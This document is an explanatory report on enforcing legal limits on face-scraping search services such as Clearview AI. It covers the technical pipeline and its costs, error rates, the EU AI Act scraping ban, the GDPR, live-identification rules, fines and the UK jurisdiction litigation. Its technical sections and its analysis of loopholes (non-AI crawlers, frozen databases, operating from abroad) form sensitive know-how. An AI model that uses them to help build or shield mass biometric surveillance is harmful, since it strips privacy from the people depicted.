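# Enforcing legal limits on scraping faces for face recognition

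## How scraped photographs become a face search service

A face search service identifies strangers from a photograph. Its operator copies pictures of faces from public web pages, normally without asking the people in them, and lets customers compare a new photograph with the collection. The best-known operator is Clearview AI, a private company in New York that sells to police forces and other government agencies and advertises a collection of more than 70 billion images.

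Several laws restrict the practice. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies use biometric data to identify people only under narrow exceptions. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans building face recognition databases through untargeted scraping, in which software collects as many face images as it can without focusing on particular people. The UK keeps its own version of the GDPR. In the United States, a few states, including Illinois, have passed laws on face data. Most of what is known about enforcing these limits comes from the case of Clearview, whose collection kept growing while regulators in several countries ruled against it.

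### From a web page to a list of candidates

Collection starts with a crawler, a program that opens web pages one after another and saves their contents. According to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), an article on the Czech site Lupa.cz, Clearview's crawlers search Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, news sites and public registers and download every picture that shows a human face. With the face data, the company stores the source page's address and description, and sometimes a location. Later identification relies largely on the address, because a link to someone's profile can reveal whose face it is. Clearview also signed a contract to buy Social Security numbers and mugshots, but the deal fell apart and went to arbitration, according to 404 Media's *Facial Recognition Company Clearview Attempted to Buy Social Security Numbers and Mugshots*.

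Detection software then locates each face in a picture and cuts it out. A group photograph yields several faces, including those of bystanders who never posted anything.

Next, a neural network converts each face into a face template, a list of numbers that software uses to compare faces. The numbers are abstract and do not stand for particular parts of the face, as Terence Liu, now Clearview's head of engineering, explained in Biometric Update's *How Clearview developed its method for fast search*. Popular accounts, including Vlačihová's, describe them as measurements such as the distance between the eyes or the shape of the jaw, which is misleading for current systems. Engineers start with photographs already sorted by person and adjust the network until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce very different ones. Clearview's training set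 held 70 million images in 2022, as its then chief executive told Biometric Update in *Clearview patent on method for scaling biometric training dataset*.

Software usually measures how close two templates are by their cosine similarity. It multiplies the templates number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of the two templates. The score is near 1 for two good pictures of the same person and much lower for pictures of different people. Computing the template also changes the legal position, since, as Vlačihová notes, an ordinary photograph is not biometric data under the GDPR until software extracts a template from it.

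Comparing a new face with every stored template works for a few million images. Above a billion, Liu said, speed "became more of a research problem". To solve this, Clearview sorts similar templates into groups, which Liu calls buckets, and keeps the buckets on disk. A much smaller index in fast memory shows which buckets resemble a given face, and the search opens only those, so it can miss a true match in an unopened bucket. The company claims that the change cut computing costs by 80 percent and raised capacity tenfold. Biometric Update's *Clearview's new storage system reduces stress on CPUs for database scalability* reported that Clearview built the system on two free open-source programs, Faiss and RocksDB. A competitor could start from the same programs.

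An officer uploads a picture, perhaps a still from a cash machine camera, and the same network turns it into a template. The search returns the most similar pictures with links to the pages they came from (Fortune, 2020). *Clearview AI* (Roberts-Lewis, 2023) gives a Venmo payment account and a university website as examples of linked pages. Nothing in the collection ties the pictures of one person together. Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's co-founder and for years its chief executive, said in ID Tech's *Clearview Doesn't Know How Many Individuals Are in Its Database* that the system has no concept of an identity, "just an ordered list of results", and that the company cannot count the people in it. So far, customers have had to work out the person's name from the results themselves. A Clearview prototype would automate part of this work by researching a person's online identity, background and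 associates, according to Kimery (2026) in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*.

### What it costs to keep 70 billion faces

A template of 512 numbers, a common length in published face recognition models, takes 2,048 bytes if each number takes 4 bytes. At one template per image, 70 billion images would require about 143 terabytes. Group photographs would increase the total because they contain several faces, while compression would reduce it.

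Storing the templates would cost a company little. *Case Study*, by Liu, who blogs as terencezl (2026), puts cloud storage at roughly $20 a month per tebibyte (about 1.1 terabytes), or some $2,600 a month for all the templates. Searching costs more, though still not much. Liu priced a larger job, a hundred searches a second over 100 billion lists of 1,024 numbers each, at $9.44 an hour for two rented servers, or about $6,800 a month. He kept the price down partly by storing each number in one byte, which he says lowers accuracy by less than 0.01. Doing the same with the templates would shrink them from 143 terabytes to 36. His figures are for a commercial database product, not Clearview's own spending, but he runs Clearview's engineering.

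Copies of the pictures take far more room. At an assumed 100 kilobytes each, 70 billion pictures fill 7,000 terabytes, which cost around $1.5 million a year to store at Liu's price. Clearview raised $30 million from investors in 2021 alone, so cost does little to keep newcomers out of this business.

### Why a result is only a lead

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that software wrongly scores as a match. It depends on the threshold, the similarity score above which the operator counts two faces as the same. One in a million is a standard setting in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, as ID Tech's *New Facephi Algo Achieves Strong Accuracy Score in Latest NIST Test* (2025) illustrates. At that rate, a single search of 70 billion templates would produce about 70,000 false candidates,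 assuming that it covers all of them and that every comparison carries the same risk.

The best software gives far fewer false matches than one per million comparisons. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, ran 331,201 searches for people who were absent from a gallery of 12 million mugshots, nearly 4 trillion comparisons. With the two most accurate algorithms, they could tighten the threshold until only one search in 400 gave a false match before the software began to miss many true matches. That is 828 false matches, or about one per 5 billion comparisons. At that rate, a search of 70 billion templates would still yield about 14 false candidates. Mugshots are also easier to match than many other photographs because they are frontal and evenly lit. In the same tests, error rates on pictures from self-service kiosks were often above 20 percent.

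Neither calculation describes a real list exactly, because errors cluster on siblings, twins and lookalikes, and one lookalike with hundreds of pictures online can account for hundreds of the false candidates. If the right person is in the collection, their pictures will usually rank at the top. In the mugshot tests, the best algorithms failed to put the right face first in only about 0.1 percent of searches. The danger comes when the right person is missing, because an investigative search still returns a list, with the most similar-looking stranger at the top.

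A larger collection of photographs tends to contain closer lookalikes. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 mugshots, took the most similar wrong face from each, and placed it in a six-picture police lineup. Witnesses picked the innocent person more often, and with more confidence, as the gallery grew. The experiment used only eight "suspects", all Black men, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction fits earlier research on face recognition software. Human reviewers of search results face a similar difficulty. In the search that led to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Michigan, the examiner chose the ninth of 243 candidate images.

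No public test comes near Clearview's scale. According to the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026), NIST's largest evaluation covered 12 million identities, and Clearview advertises nearly 6,000 times as many images. Clearview placed among the top ten of nearly 100 vendors in NIST's search test in November 2021, according to Liu's site, terencezl. That result is good evidence of how the software performs on millions of photographs but weak evidence of how it performs on billions.

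### Clearview's start, exposure and growth

Ton-That, an Australian-born programmer, and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview in 2017. The company operated secretively at first and even published false information about its address and staff. It won users by offering free trials to individual police officers instead of approaching their departments. In January 2020 *The New York Times* exposed it in an investigation headlined "The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It".

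A few weeks later, Clearview lost its customer list in a data breach. Journalists who obtained the list found that accounts at about 2,200 organisations in 27 countries had run searches. Clearview had presented the service as a tool for law enforcement only, but Fortune reported that its clients included Walmart and the National Basketball Association. Around the same time, Apple removed Clearview's app for breaking the rules of a programme meant for companies' internal apps. From the list, privacy regulators abroad could tell where to ask whether their own police had run searches.

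Fortune reported in March 2020 that the collection held 3 billion images. Two years later the company announced more than 20 billion, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images*. Ton-That claimed in June 2024 that the database had reached 50 billion images and that police had run two million searches, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. Vlačihová puts the total for May 2025 at over 60 billion, and Biometric Update's 2026 company profile, *Clearview AI*, lists "70+ billion".

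These figures all come from the company, which has overstated its prospects before. IAPP's *Clearview AI tells investors it could have 100B facial images* (2022), citing *The Washington Post*, reports that in early 2022 the company told investors it could reach 100 billion images within a year and that "almost everyone in the world will be identifiable". The same presentation put collection at 1.5 billion images a month, which would have added only 18 billion in that year. Between March 2022 and September 2026, the claimed total grew by a little over 0.9 billion a month. Even so, it more than tripled after Italy, Greece and the UK fined the company in 2022.

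Clearview restricts who may search, but consumer services are open to anyone. The best known is PimEyes, which started in Poland and lets users upload a face to see where else it appears online, with a paid subscription for the links. It has also faced regulatory proceedings. FaceCheck.ID offers a similar service. These services can put their customers at risk too. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* reported that ClarityCheck, which combines reverse image search with identity checks, had left a database with more than 9 million user images open to the internet.

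### The parties and the legal tools

Disputes over scraped faces involve five parties. The person depicted often doesn't know that a template exists. The website that published the picture usually forbids scraping in its terms of use. In February 2020, Google, YouTube, Facebook and Venmo sent Clearview letters demanding that it stop, but a sender must go to court to enforce such a demand. Ton-That replied that the First Amendment to the US Constitution gave his company a right to public information. The operator runs the crawler and the search. The customer, often a police force, may break its own country's law by using the service, regardless of the operator's legal position. The regulator is usually a data protection authority, the public body that enforces privacy law in a country or region. For the AI Act, each EU country appoints a market surveillance authority, which may be a different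 body.

A regulator can fine an operator without asking a judge first, although the operator can appeal to a court. The fine goes to the state, not to the people in the pictures. The regulator can also order the operator to delete data it has already collected. If the operator ignores both the fine and the order, the regulator has to find assets it can seize or go to court.

A court order carries a heavier threat, because disobeying it can lead to escalating penalties and, in some countries, prison. Its reach is also limited, because a court in Athens cannot send bailiffs to New York and an American court will not automatically enforce a Greek decision.

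People whose photographs were scraped can sue the company themselves only if they have a private right of action, meaning a law that lets individuals sue without waiting for a regulator. They may also need a law that provides statutory damages, a fixed sum per person or per violation, because few people can prove the loss a scraped photograph caused them. One claimant can often sue for a whole group in a class action. Many of these cases end in a settlement, a contract in which the company pays or changes its conduct and the claimants drop the case. If the company is based abroad, both regulators and claimants must first show that it falls within the law's territorial scope, meaning that the law applies to it.

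## What EU law forbids and what it leaves out

Two sets of EU rules apply to scraped faces. The AI Act bans one way of building a face recognition database. Data protection law is older and broader, and it governs any use of people's faces to identify them, no matter who collected the pictures or when. The GDPR applies to companies, and the Law Enforcement Directive applies to police and prosecutors dealing with crime. The AI Act ban gets more attention, but a company can avoid it in ways that would not exempt it from data protection law.

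### The scraping ban and its four conditions

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that build or enlarge face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or surveillance cameras. Nobody may supply such a system in the EU, put one into service for that purpose or use one. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers justified the ban by citing a feeling of mass surveillance and gross violations of privacy.

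Most of the detail comes from guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published two days after the ban took effect. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In them the European Commission breaks the ban into four conditions, and it applies only if all four hold:

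1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. The aim is to create or expand a face recognition database.
3. AI tools fill the database by untargeted scraping.
4. The images come from the internet or from CCTV footage.

The ban covers supplying a system even when the customer pays nothing and gets only online access. It would cover free trials like the ones Clearview once gave to individual police officers if the officers worked in the EU. It also covers an operator that runs its own scraper, because the operator is using the system, and a police force that builds a database for itself. A company abroad comes under the Act if it offers the system in the EU or if someone uses the system's results there, though this test has its own difficulties.

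The ban has no exception for police. Lawmakers seem to have intended this, so that nobody could use law enforcement to get around it, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The ban also binds Denmark and Ireland, which have opt-outs from parts of EU policing law, because lawmakers based it on the EU's internal market powers.

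The Commission tells authorities to read all the Article 5 bans narrowly, because breaches carry the Act's highest fines. But it also tells them to read the word "untargeted" in a way that does not let anyone circumvent the scraping ban. These instructions are in tension, and several of the unclear cases below depend on which one authorities give more weight.

### What counts as a database, and as untargeted

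The European Commission defines a database as any collection of data organised so that a computer can search it quickly. It need not exist only for face recognition, as long as it can be used for that. It can also be temporary or spread across many machines, so a company could not escape the definition by deleting its face templates after each session or storing them on several rented servers. Clearview's templates, which are sorted into groups for fast search, easily fit the definition.

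The Commission compares untargeted scraping to a "vacuum cleaner". Obeying robots.txt, the file that lists the pages a website's owner wants crawlers to avoid, does not make a scraper targeted. Scraping is targeted only when someone instructs the tool to collect pictures of particular people or of a predefined group, such as a wanted criminal or the victims whom human traffickers advertise on social media.

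Operators cannot avoid the ban by scraping in stages. If a company picks a new group each month and ends up with the same collection as a general sweep, the Commission treats all of the scraping as untargeted. If a system combines targeted and untargeted scraping, the ban covers the untargeted part. The Commission sets no maximum size for a "group", so an operator might define one as everybody who lives in Lyon, though the rule against working in stages suggests that this would fail.

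A harder problem arises when an officer has a photograph and wants to find where else on the internet the face appears. The Commission regards a system that runs such a search as targeted scraping, and it doubts that the matches would form a database. On that reading, a government could let its police search the whole internet for suspects' faces without breaking the ban. Germany's interior ministry drafted such a power in March 2026. The Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026) would add a section on automated biometric comparison with public internet data to the law on the Federal Criminal Police Office.

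Lewandowski (2025) examined whether the police need a database for biometric matching. His report for the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, *Braucht die Polizei eine Datenbank zum biometrischen Abgleich?*, found that automated matching against internet pictures is not practicable without one, according to a Bundestag paper that cites it. The German parliament's research service examined the same question, including theoretical alternatives to a database, in *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026).

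Arithmetic supports Lewandowski. A search engine that stored nothing in advance would have to download every picture again for each query. If pictures average 100 kilobytes, as assumed earlier, downloading 70 billion of them over a 10-gigabit connection would take about 65 days. A service that answers in seconds must have collected the faces beforehand, without knowing whom anyone would later look for, so its collection is untargeted even though each query is targeted. The Commission's own rules on mixed systems and temporary databases therefore count against its example.

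Police could instead run an ordinary text search for a name or nickname, then compare faces only within the few hundred results. This would be much closer to targeted scraping, but it would find far fewer people because it works only when police already know something about the person.

### What falls outside the ban

The ban protects faces only. A company that scrapes voice recordings to identify speakers does not breach it, according to the European Commission.

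The ban also covers only scraping that involves AI, which could become a serious weakness. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A basic crawler does not do this, so a company could download pictures with one, run face detection on its own servers afterwards, and argue that the scraping did not involve AI. The Commission's third condition, that the scraping uses AI tools, gives this argument some support.

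Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through scraping. Downloaded pictures become such a database only once a neural network has computed templates from them. The Commission illustrates the ban with a company much like Clearview that uses a scraper to pick out images containing faces. A court would probably treat the crawler and the network as one system, since otherwise companies could easily avoid the ban by separating them. A company could still argue that they are separate systems, relying on the instruction to read Article 5 narrowly.

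The ban also does not cover collections that nobody uses to recognise people. The Commission gives the example of pictures used to train or test AI models, provided that nobody identifies the people in them. It also exempts mass collection of faces to build image generators that depict fictitious people, because these systems do not recognise anyone real.

Other exclusions apply to the whole Act. It does not cover systems built solely for scientific research, or development work before a product reaches the market, although it does cover tests in real-world conditions. It also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of agency uses them. A company that sells the same face search to an intelligence service and a police force therefore has to comply.

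The ban concerns the database, not the identification of people. Other rules, mostly in data protection law, govern that.

### What data protection law adds

A company that identifies people by their faces must satisfy two articles of the GDPR. One of them, Article 6, lists six legal bases for using personal data: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, and the company's legitimate interests, unless the person's own interests outweigh them. Using personal data without one of these bases is unlawful. The list is complete, as the Dutch government noted in an answer to the lower house of parliament about Meta training AI on users' photos.

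Article 9 also forbids using biometric data to identify a person unless one of ten exceptions applies, including explicit consent, a substantial public interest set out in law, and data that the person has "manifestly made public". Legitimate interests are not an exception, though they are the obvious basis for a scraping company to claim, since it can hardly ask billions of people for consent and has no contract with them.

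Regulators disagree about how much ordinary scraping that basis covers. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU Regulator Adopts Restrictive GDPR Position on Data Scraping Impacting AI Technologies* (2024), the Dutch data protection authority announced that it would treat much private scraping of personal data as a breach of the GDPR, and Dutch lawmakers and the European Commission criticized this position. The dispute hardly affects face search, because a company that won the argument under Article 6 would still need an exception under Article 9.

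Posting a picture of one's face on social media is not consent to its inclusion in a face recognition database, because consent under the GDPR must be specific and informed. Someone who puts a holiday photograph on Instagram agrees to let others see it, but does not know that the company in New York will make a face template from it. The Commission takes the same view in its guidelines. Many of the people in the pictures also did not post them themselves.

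The exception for data "manifestly made public" covers only what the person concerned published, so the company cannot rely on it for pictures posted by friends, employers or newspapers. Even people who post their own portraits publish only a photograph, while Article 9 protects the template that the company makes from it.

The Italian, French and Dutch data protection authorities found that Clearview had breached Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR and people's rights to see their data and have it erased, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Italian authority also found that Clearview had broken the principles of transparency and purpose limitation, and had kept data longer than it needed to. All three decisions were based on the GDPR and came before the AI Act ban began to apply.

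Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive lets police process biometric data for identification only where this is strictly necessary and comes with appropriate safeguards. EU or national law must also authorise the processing, unless it protects someone's vital interests or concerns data that the person has manifestly made public. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that untargeted scraping does not seem to meet these conditions, whereas a database of footage from one investigation might. Unlike the AI Act's scraping ban, the directive allows a search to be weighed against the seriousness of the crime.

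The Commission's guidelines describe a case in which police want to find the organiser of an unannounced protest, so they compare stills from street cameras with photographs on social media. The Commission considers that the AI Act does not prohibit this, but doubts that it is strictly necessary, as Article 10 requires. It modelled the case on *Glukhin v Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found that using face recognition against a protester was disproportionate because he had endangered neither public order nor transport safety. The Commission does not explain how police could compare one face with social media at large without the kind of database that Article 5(1)(e) bans.

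### Old databases, and databases built abroad

The words "create or expand" may leave a gap for, for example, a company that stopped collecting faces on 1 February 2025 but has sold searches of its database ever since. The European Commission writes that databases from before the ban must comply with data protection rules if nobody expands them with AI scraping, but it does not say that they breach the AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum infers that police might keep searching them without breaking the ban.

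There are good reasons to think the gap is real. Lawmakers could ban the use of face recognition, as they did for live cameras in Article 5(1)(h), but for scraping they banned the tools that fill the database. A company facing the Act's highest fines can also fairly expect not to be punished for something the text does not mention, which is the Commission's argument for reading the bans narrowly.

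The Act's bans apply to AI systems whatever their age, and its transitional protection for older high-risk systems expressly does not exempt them from Article 5. The scraping ban therefore covers an old system that still scrapes, but it does not cover one that only searches a collection no longer being added to, because searching is not scraping.

Data protection law does more to address this gap. Storing a template is processing, and so is every search. A company that had no legal basis for collecting a face in 2019 does not gain one with time, and it needs a legal basis for each later use as well. The Commission mentions both the collection of faces and the use of these databases when it says that no legal basis is available under the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise finds that the directive's strict requirements lead to much the same result as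 the AI Act. The gap therefore removes one ground for action and one set of fines, but it does not make the search lawful. It would mainly benefit a government that passed a law letting police search an old collection and then argued that the searches were strictly necessary.

For Clearview itself the gap may not matter, because on its own figures the collection has kept growing since the ban began.

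The Future of Privacy Forum leaves open whether European police may use a database that someone built outside the EU. The police could argue that the scraping took place elsewhere and that they only run searches. The opposing argument is that the crawler, the templates and the search depend on each other and form one system, so a company that offers the service to a European force supplies a system that expands a database, and the force uses it. The Commission's example of a Clearview-like service describes scraping, templates and user searches together, which favours the second argument for any service whose database is still growing. If a foreign database is no longer growing, the question is again one of data protection law.

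European police could also ask colleagues abroad to run the search. The AI Act does not apply to a foreign authority that uses AI under a law enforcement agreement with the EU or a member state, so long as the foreign country provides adequate safeguards for people's rights. The exclusion can extend to private companies working for that authority. But the Commission notes that the European force receiving the result must still make sure its own use complies with EU law. If a Dutch detective asks an American agency to search a scraped database, the agency may be exempt, but the detective is still bound by EU law when using the result.

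### The separate limit on live face recognition

Article 5(1)(h) covers a different practice, which the Act calls real-time remote biometric identification. Here, police identify people from live camera images in public places. The article bans only the use of these systems for law enforcement, so companies may still sell them. Identification still counts as real-time after a short delay, but not after a significant one. The Commission considers a delay significant at least once the person has probably left the place. Scanning everyone who enters a concert is real-time use, but running the recording through the software afterwards to find out who started a fight is not. Shops, stadiums and stations count as public places, while websites, prisons and border control points do not.

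Police may use live identification for three purposes, if it is strictly necessary:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing persons
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect or offender in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, including murder, rape and armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country

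These exceptions apply only where a member state has passed a law allowing the use. In Germany, the Bundestag voted in July 2026 to allow live face recognition by the federal police, as taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) reported. EU law also requires a judge or an independent authority to approve each use, though in urgent cases police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. The force must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and report each use to the regulators. Officers may not make a decision that harms someone based only on a match.

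In one of the Commission's examples, police know roughly what a burglar looks like and scan faces in one neighbourhood for a weekend. This is illegal because residential burglary is not on the list of crimes. A shopping centre that scans for shoplifters on its own account does not break Article 5(1)(h), but it does if the police have entrusted it with the task. The GDPR applies even when the centre acts on its own account, and a Dutch supermarket had to do without live face recognition because it lacked a legal basis.

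The ban on live face recognition does not depend on where the comparison pictures came from. Most searches of a scraped database fall outside it, since an officer usually uploads a still from an earlier recording. But the Commission thinks the ban may apply when an officer secretly photographs someone with a phone and immediately runs the picture through a database. Doing that with a service like Clearview's could raise problems under both this ban and the one on scraping.

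### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation added two bans to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026. They concern AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

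The amendment leaves the scraping ban unchanged. It adds to Article 5 only the two new points and two paragraphs explaining them. The marked-up text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the international law firm Osborne Clarke, shows point (e) in its original wording. Lawmakers amended Article 5 without closing the gap for old databases.

EU lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, the category below the outright bans. The delay affects face search because the category includes remote biometric identification from recorded images. Under the original timetable, extra safeguards for such police searches would have applied from August 2026. For many searches, these include approval by a judge or another authority whose decisions are binding. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into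 regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in service before the new date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

A police force that buys a face search system for recorded images in 2026 may not have to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules for almost four years. Until then, enforcement has to rely on the scraping ban, the limit on live use and the Law Enforcement Directive.

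### The maximum fines

An organisation that breaks an Article 5 ban in the AI Act can be fined up to €35 million or, if it is a company, up to 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of Articles 6 and 9, the GDPR sets a maximum of €20 million or 4 percent of turnover, again whichever is higher. Under both laws, the percentage gives the higher maximum when turnover exceeds €500 million.

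For small and medium-sized companies, roughly those with fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million in turnover, the maximum fine under the AI Act is the lower of the two figures. A scraping company of that size with a turnover of €20 million would face at most €1.4 million under the AI Act, but up to €20 million under the GDPR. The AI Act is therefore a weaker threat to a small specialist firm than the GDPR, despite its higher headline figure. The 2026 amendment gave somewhat larger companies (small mid-caps) similar relief for other breaches, but not for breaches of Article 5.

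Each member state decides whether and to what extent police forces and other public bodies can be fined under the AI Act, while EU institutions face fines of at most €1.5 million. The Act's penalties have been available only since 2 August 2025, six months after the bans began. The Commission maintains that the bans had direct effect during those six months, so people could ask a national court for an injunction without waiting for a regulator.

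### Five cases

Lawmakers wrote the ban to cover firms that add new faces every day. If such a firm offers its service in the EU, all four conditions hold, even if it respects robots.txt and removes people on request. The firm could still argue that its crawler contains no AI, or that the Act does not reach it. The first argument would not help it under the GDPR.

The scraping ban probably does not apply to a firm that sells access to an old database, if the collection really is frozen. Adding even a single batch of newly scraped faces would count as expansion and bring the firm under the ban. Recomputing the old templates with a better neural network probably would not, because it adds no pictures. The firm would still breach the GDPR each time it stored or searched a template without a legal basis, and a police customer would have to show strict necessity. The collection also loses value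 every year, as the faces in it age and it lacks people who have since become adults.

Police can lawfully collect pictures of a suspect's known associates under the AI Act, because the group is defined in advance and the collection is therefore targeted. But if a suspect has 300 online contacts and each of those has 300 more, collecting pictures of the contacts' contacts could take in up to 90,000 people, nearly all of them unconnected with the crime. As the circle grows, the result is at some point the same as untargeted scraping, and the Commission's rule on working in stages would apply. The Law Enforcement Directive would probably stop the police earlier, since they would have to justify why pictures of a contact's contacts are strictly necessary to the investigation.

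A developer who collects millions of faces to train an image generator falls outside the scraping ban if the system only makes pictures of fictitious people. This exemption is in some tension with the Commission's statement that a database falls under the ban if it *can* serve for face recognition. A folder of unlabelled portraits is unlikely to meet that test, but a set sorted by named individuals, like those engineers use to train face recognition software, is much more likely to.

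The developer still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Article 9 applies only if the developer processes the faces to identify individuals. Copyright may also protect the photographs. The GDPR may still apply to the model after training. At the Irish authority's request, the EDPB (2024), the board that brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considered when a trained model counts as anonymous and concluded that this must be assessed case by case. If the generator can also produce intimate images of real people, the new ban from the 2026 amendment becomes relevant.

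The AI Act imposes no duties on private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a hobbyist who writes a script to scrape faces at home out of curiosity is probably outside the ban. The exemption ends if the hobbyist regularly earns money from the script or uses it for a crime such as stalking. It is less clear whether the ban covers publishing the code. The Act's general exemption for open-source software does not apply to systems banned by Article 5, but a system counts as placed on the market only if it is supplied through commercial activity, and a free upload by an amateur may not qualify.

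The GDPR has its own exemption for personal and household activities, which the EU's Court of Justice reads narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014), the court refused the exemption to a Czech householder whose security camera also filmed the public footpath. Someone who gathers the faces of thousands of strangers has a weaker claim to it than he did.

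## Showing that the law reaches a company abroad

When the British regulator fined Clearview in 2022, the company had no office in Britain and no British customers. It has argued ever since that British law does not apply to it. A regulator has to defeat that argument for a fine to stand. Both the GDPR and the AI Act can apply to foreign companies. The GDPR's reach depends mainly on where the people in the data are, and the AI Act's on where the system or its results go.

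### Customers or monitoring: the GDPR's test

A company with an establishment in the EU, such as a branch office, falls under the GDPR through Article 3(1). Article 3(2) deals with companies that have none. The GDPR applies to them if they process data about people who are in the EU and the processing is "related to" one of two activities:

- offering goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not they pay
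- monitoring people's behaviour, as far as that behaviour takes place in the EU

Citizenship and residence do not matter, so a Brazilian tourist in Lisbon has the same protection as a local. The UK GDPR contains the same test, with the UK in place of the EU.

A face search company can avoid the test for goods and services by turning European customers away. According to the GDPR's preamble, it is not enough that Europeans can open the company's website. It must be clear that the company plans to serve them, for instance because it lets them order in their own currency. Clearview did serve British users on a trial basis. They made 721 searches between June 2019 and March 2020, according to the Upper Tribunal in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), the main judgment in the British case. The trials ended two years before Clearview was fined.

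The monitoring test doesn't require a company to have customers in Europe, so it is the obvious basis for action against one that collects European faces and sells searches in the Americas. Under the preamble, regulators should ask whether a company tracks people on the internet, including the "potential subsequent use" of profiling techniques. The EDPB's guidelines count CCTV, tracking cookies and behavioural advertising as monitoring, but the EDPB warns that not all online collection of Europeans' data qualifies and that the company's purpose matters.

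Face search fits this description awkwardly. The crawler collects pictures rather than a daily record of what someone does, and the company's customers draw the conclusions from those pictures.

### Why the AI Act probably misses a scraper that sells elsewhere

Article 2 of the AI Act covers companies that supply an AI system on the EU market or put one into service there, wherever they are based. It also covers users of AI who are located in the EU. Otherwise, suppliers and users outside the EU come under the Act only if someone uses the system's output in the EU.

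Suppose a company in Texas scrapes 10 million French faces and sells searches only to American police. It supplies nothing in the EU. Its crawler visits French websites, but the company is in Texas and its customers read the results in America. A regulator could argue that the database is itself an output of the scraping system, but the company keeps and uses the database in America too. Article 2 also lists affected people in the EU among those to whom the Act applies, but the natural reading is that this lets them complain about companies the Act already covers. The scraping ban therefore probably does not cover the Texan company.

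But if police in Ohio send a match to colleagues in Lyon who act on it, the Lyon police have used the output in the EU. The preamble refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, though, so the company could still argue that it neither planned nor knew of the transfer.

A company that offers its service to European police has no such defence. Regulators have to rely on the GDPR's monitoring test against a company that stays out of the European market. The British case is the most thorough examination of that test so far.

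### From the fine to the Court of Appeal

On 18 May 2022 the Information Commissioner, whose office (the ICO) enforces UK data protection law, issued two notices to Clearview. One imposed a fine of £7,552,800 (€9 million). The other ordered the company to stop collecting UK residents' data from the internet and to delete what it already held, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO seeks to appeal data privacy decision on Clearview AI*. The Commissioner found, among other things, that Clearview had no legal basis to process the data, had not informed people about the processing and had breached their rights to see and erase their data. He applied the EU's GDPR to the period before the end of 2020, when it still covered Britain, and the UK GDPR to the period after, so British judges have had to interpret both. He relied on the monitoring test as the basis for his power over Clearview.

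Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the regulator's decisions. The tribunal considered only whether the law applied. It heard the case in November 2022 and decided against the Commissioner in October 2023. It held that Clearview met the territorial test because its customers monitor people's behaviour and its processing is related to that monitoring. But it also held that the GDPR does not cover processing in the course of foreign governments' activities. Clearview had not rested its case on that point.

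The First-tier Tribunal refused the Commissioner permission to appeal, and he renewed his request in October 2024, according to an update to the ICO's *Information Commissioner seeks permission to appeal Clearview AI Inc ruling* (2023). In January 2025 the Upper Tribunal, the next court up, gave him permission, and in October 2025 three of its judges reversed the ruling he had appealed.

The judges upheld three of the Commissioner's four grounds of appeal. They dismissed the one about the British trials of 2019 and 2020. The Commissioner had based his fine partly on those trials, but his lawyers had not put them forward as a basis for jurisdiction at the earlier hearing, even in a 77-page written response. The judges would not fault the lower tribunal for failing to consider a point that nobody had argued. As a result, the plainest evidence that Clearview had done business in Britain played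 no part in the dispute over whether British law applied to it. Regulators elsewhere would do well to plead every possible basis for jurisdiction from the start.

Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. By then the Information Commission had replaced the Commissioner as the opposing party (Crane, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope of GDPR*, 2026). As far as public reports show, the court had not ruled by early December 2026.

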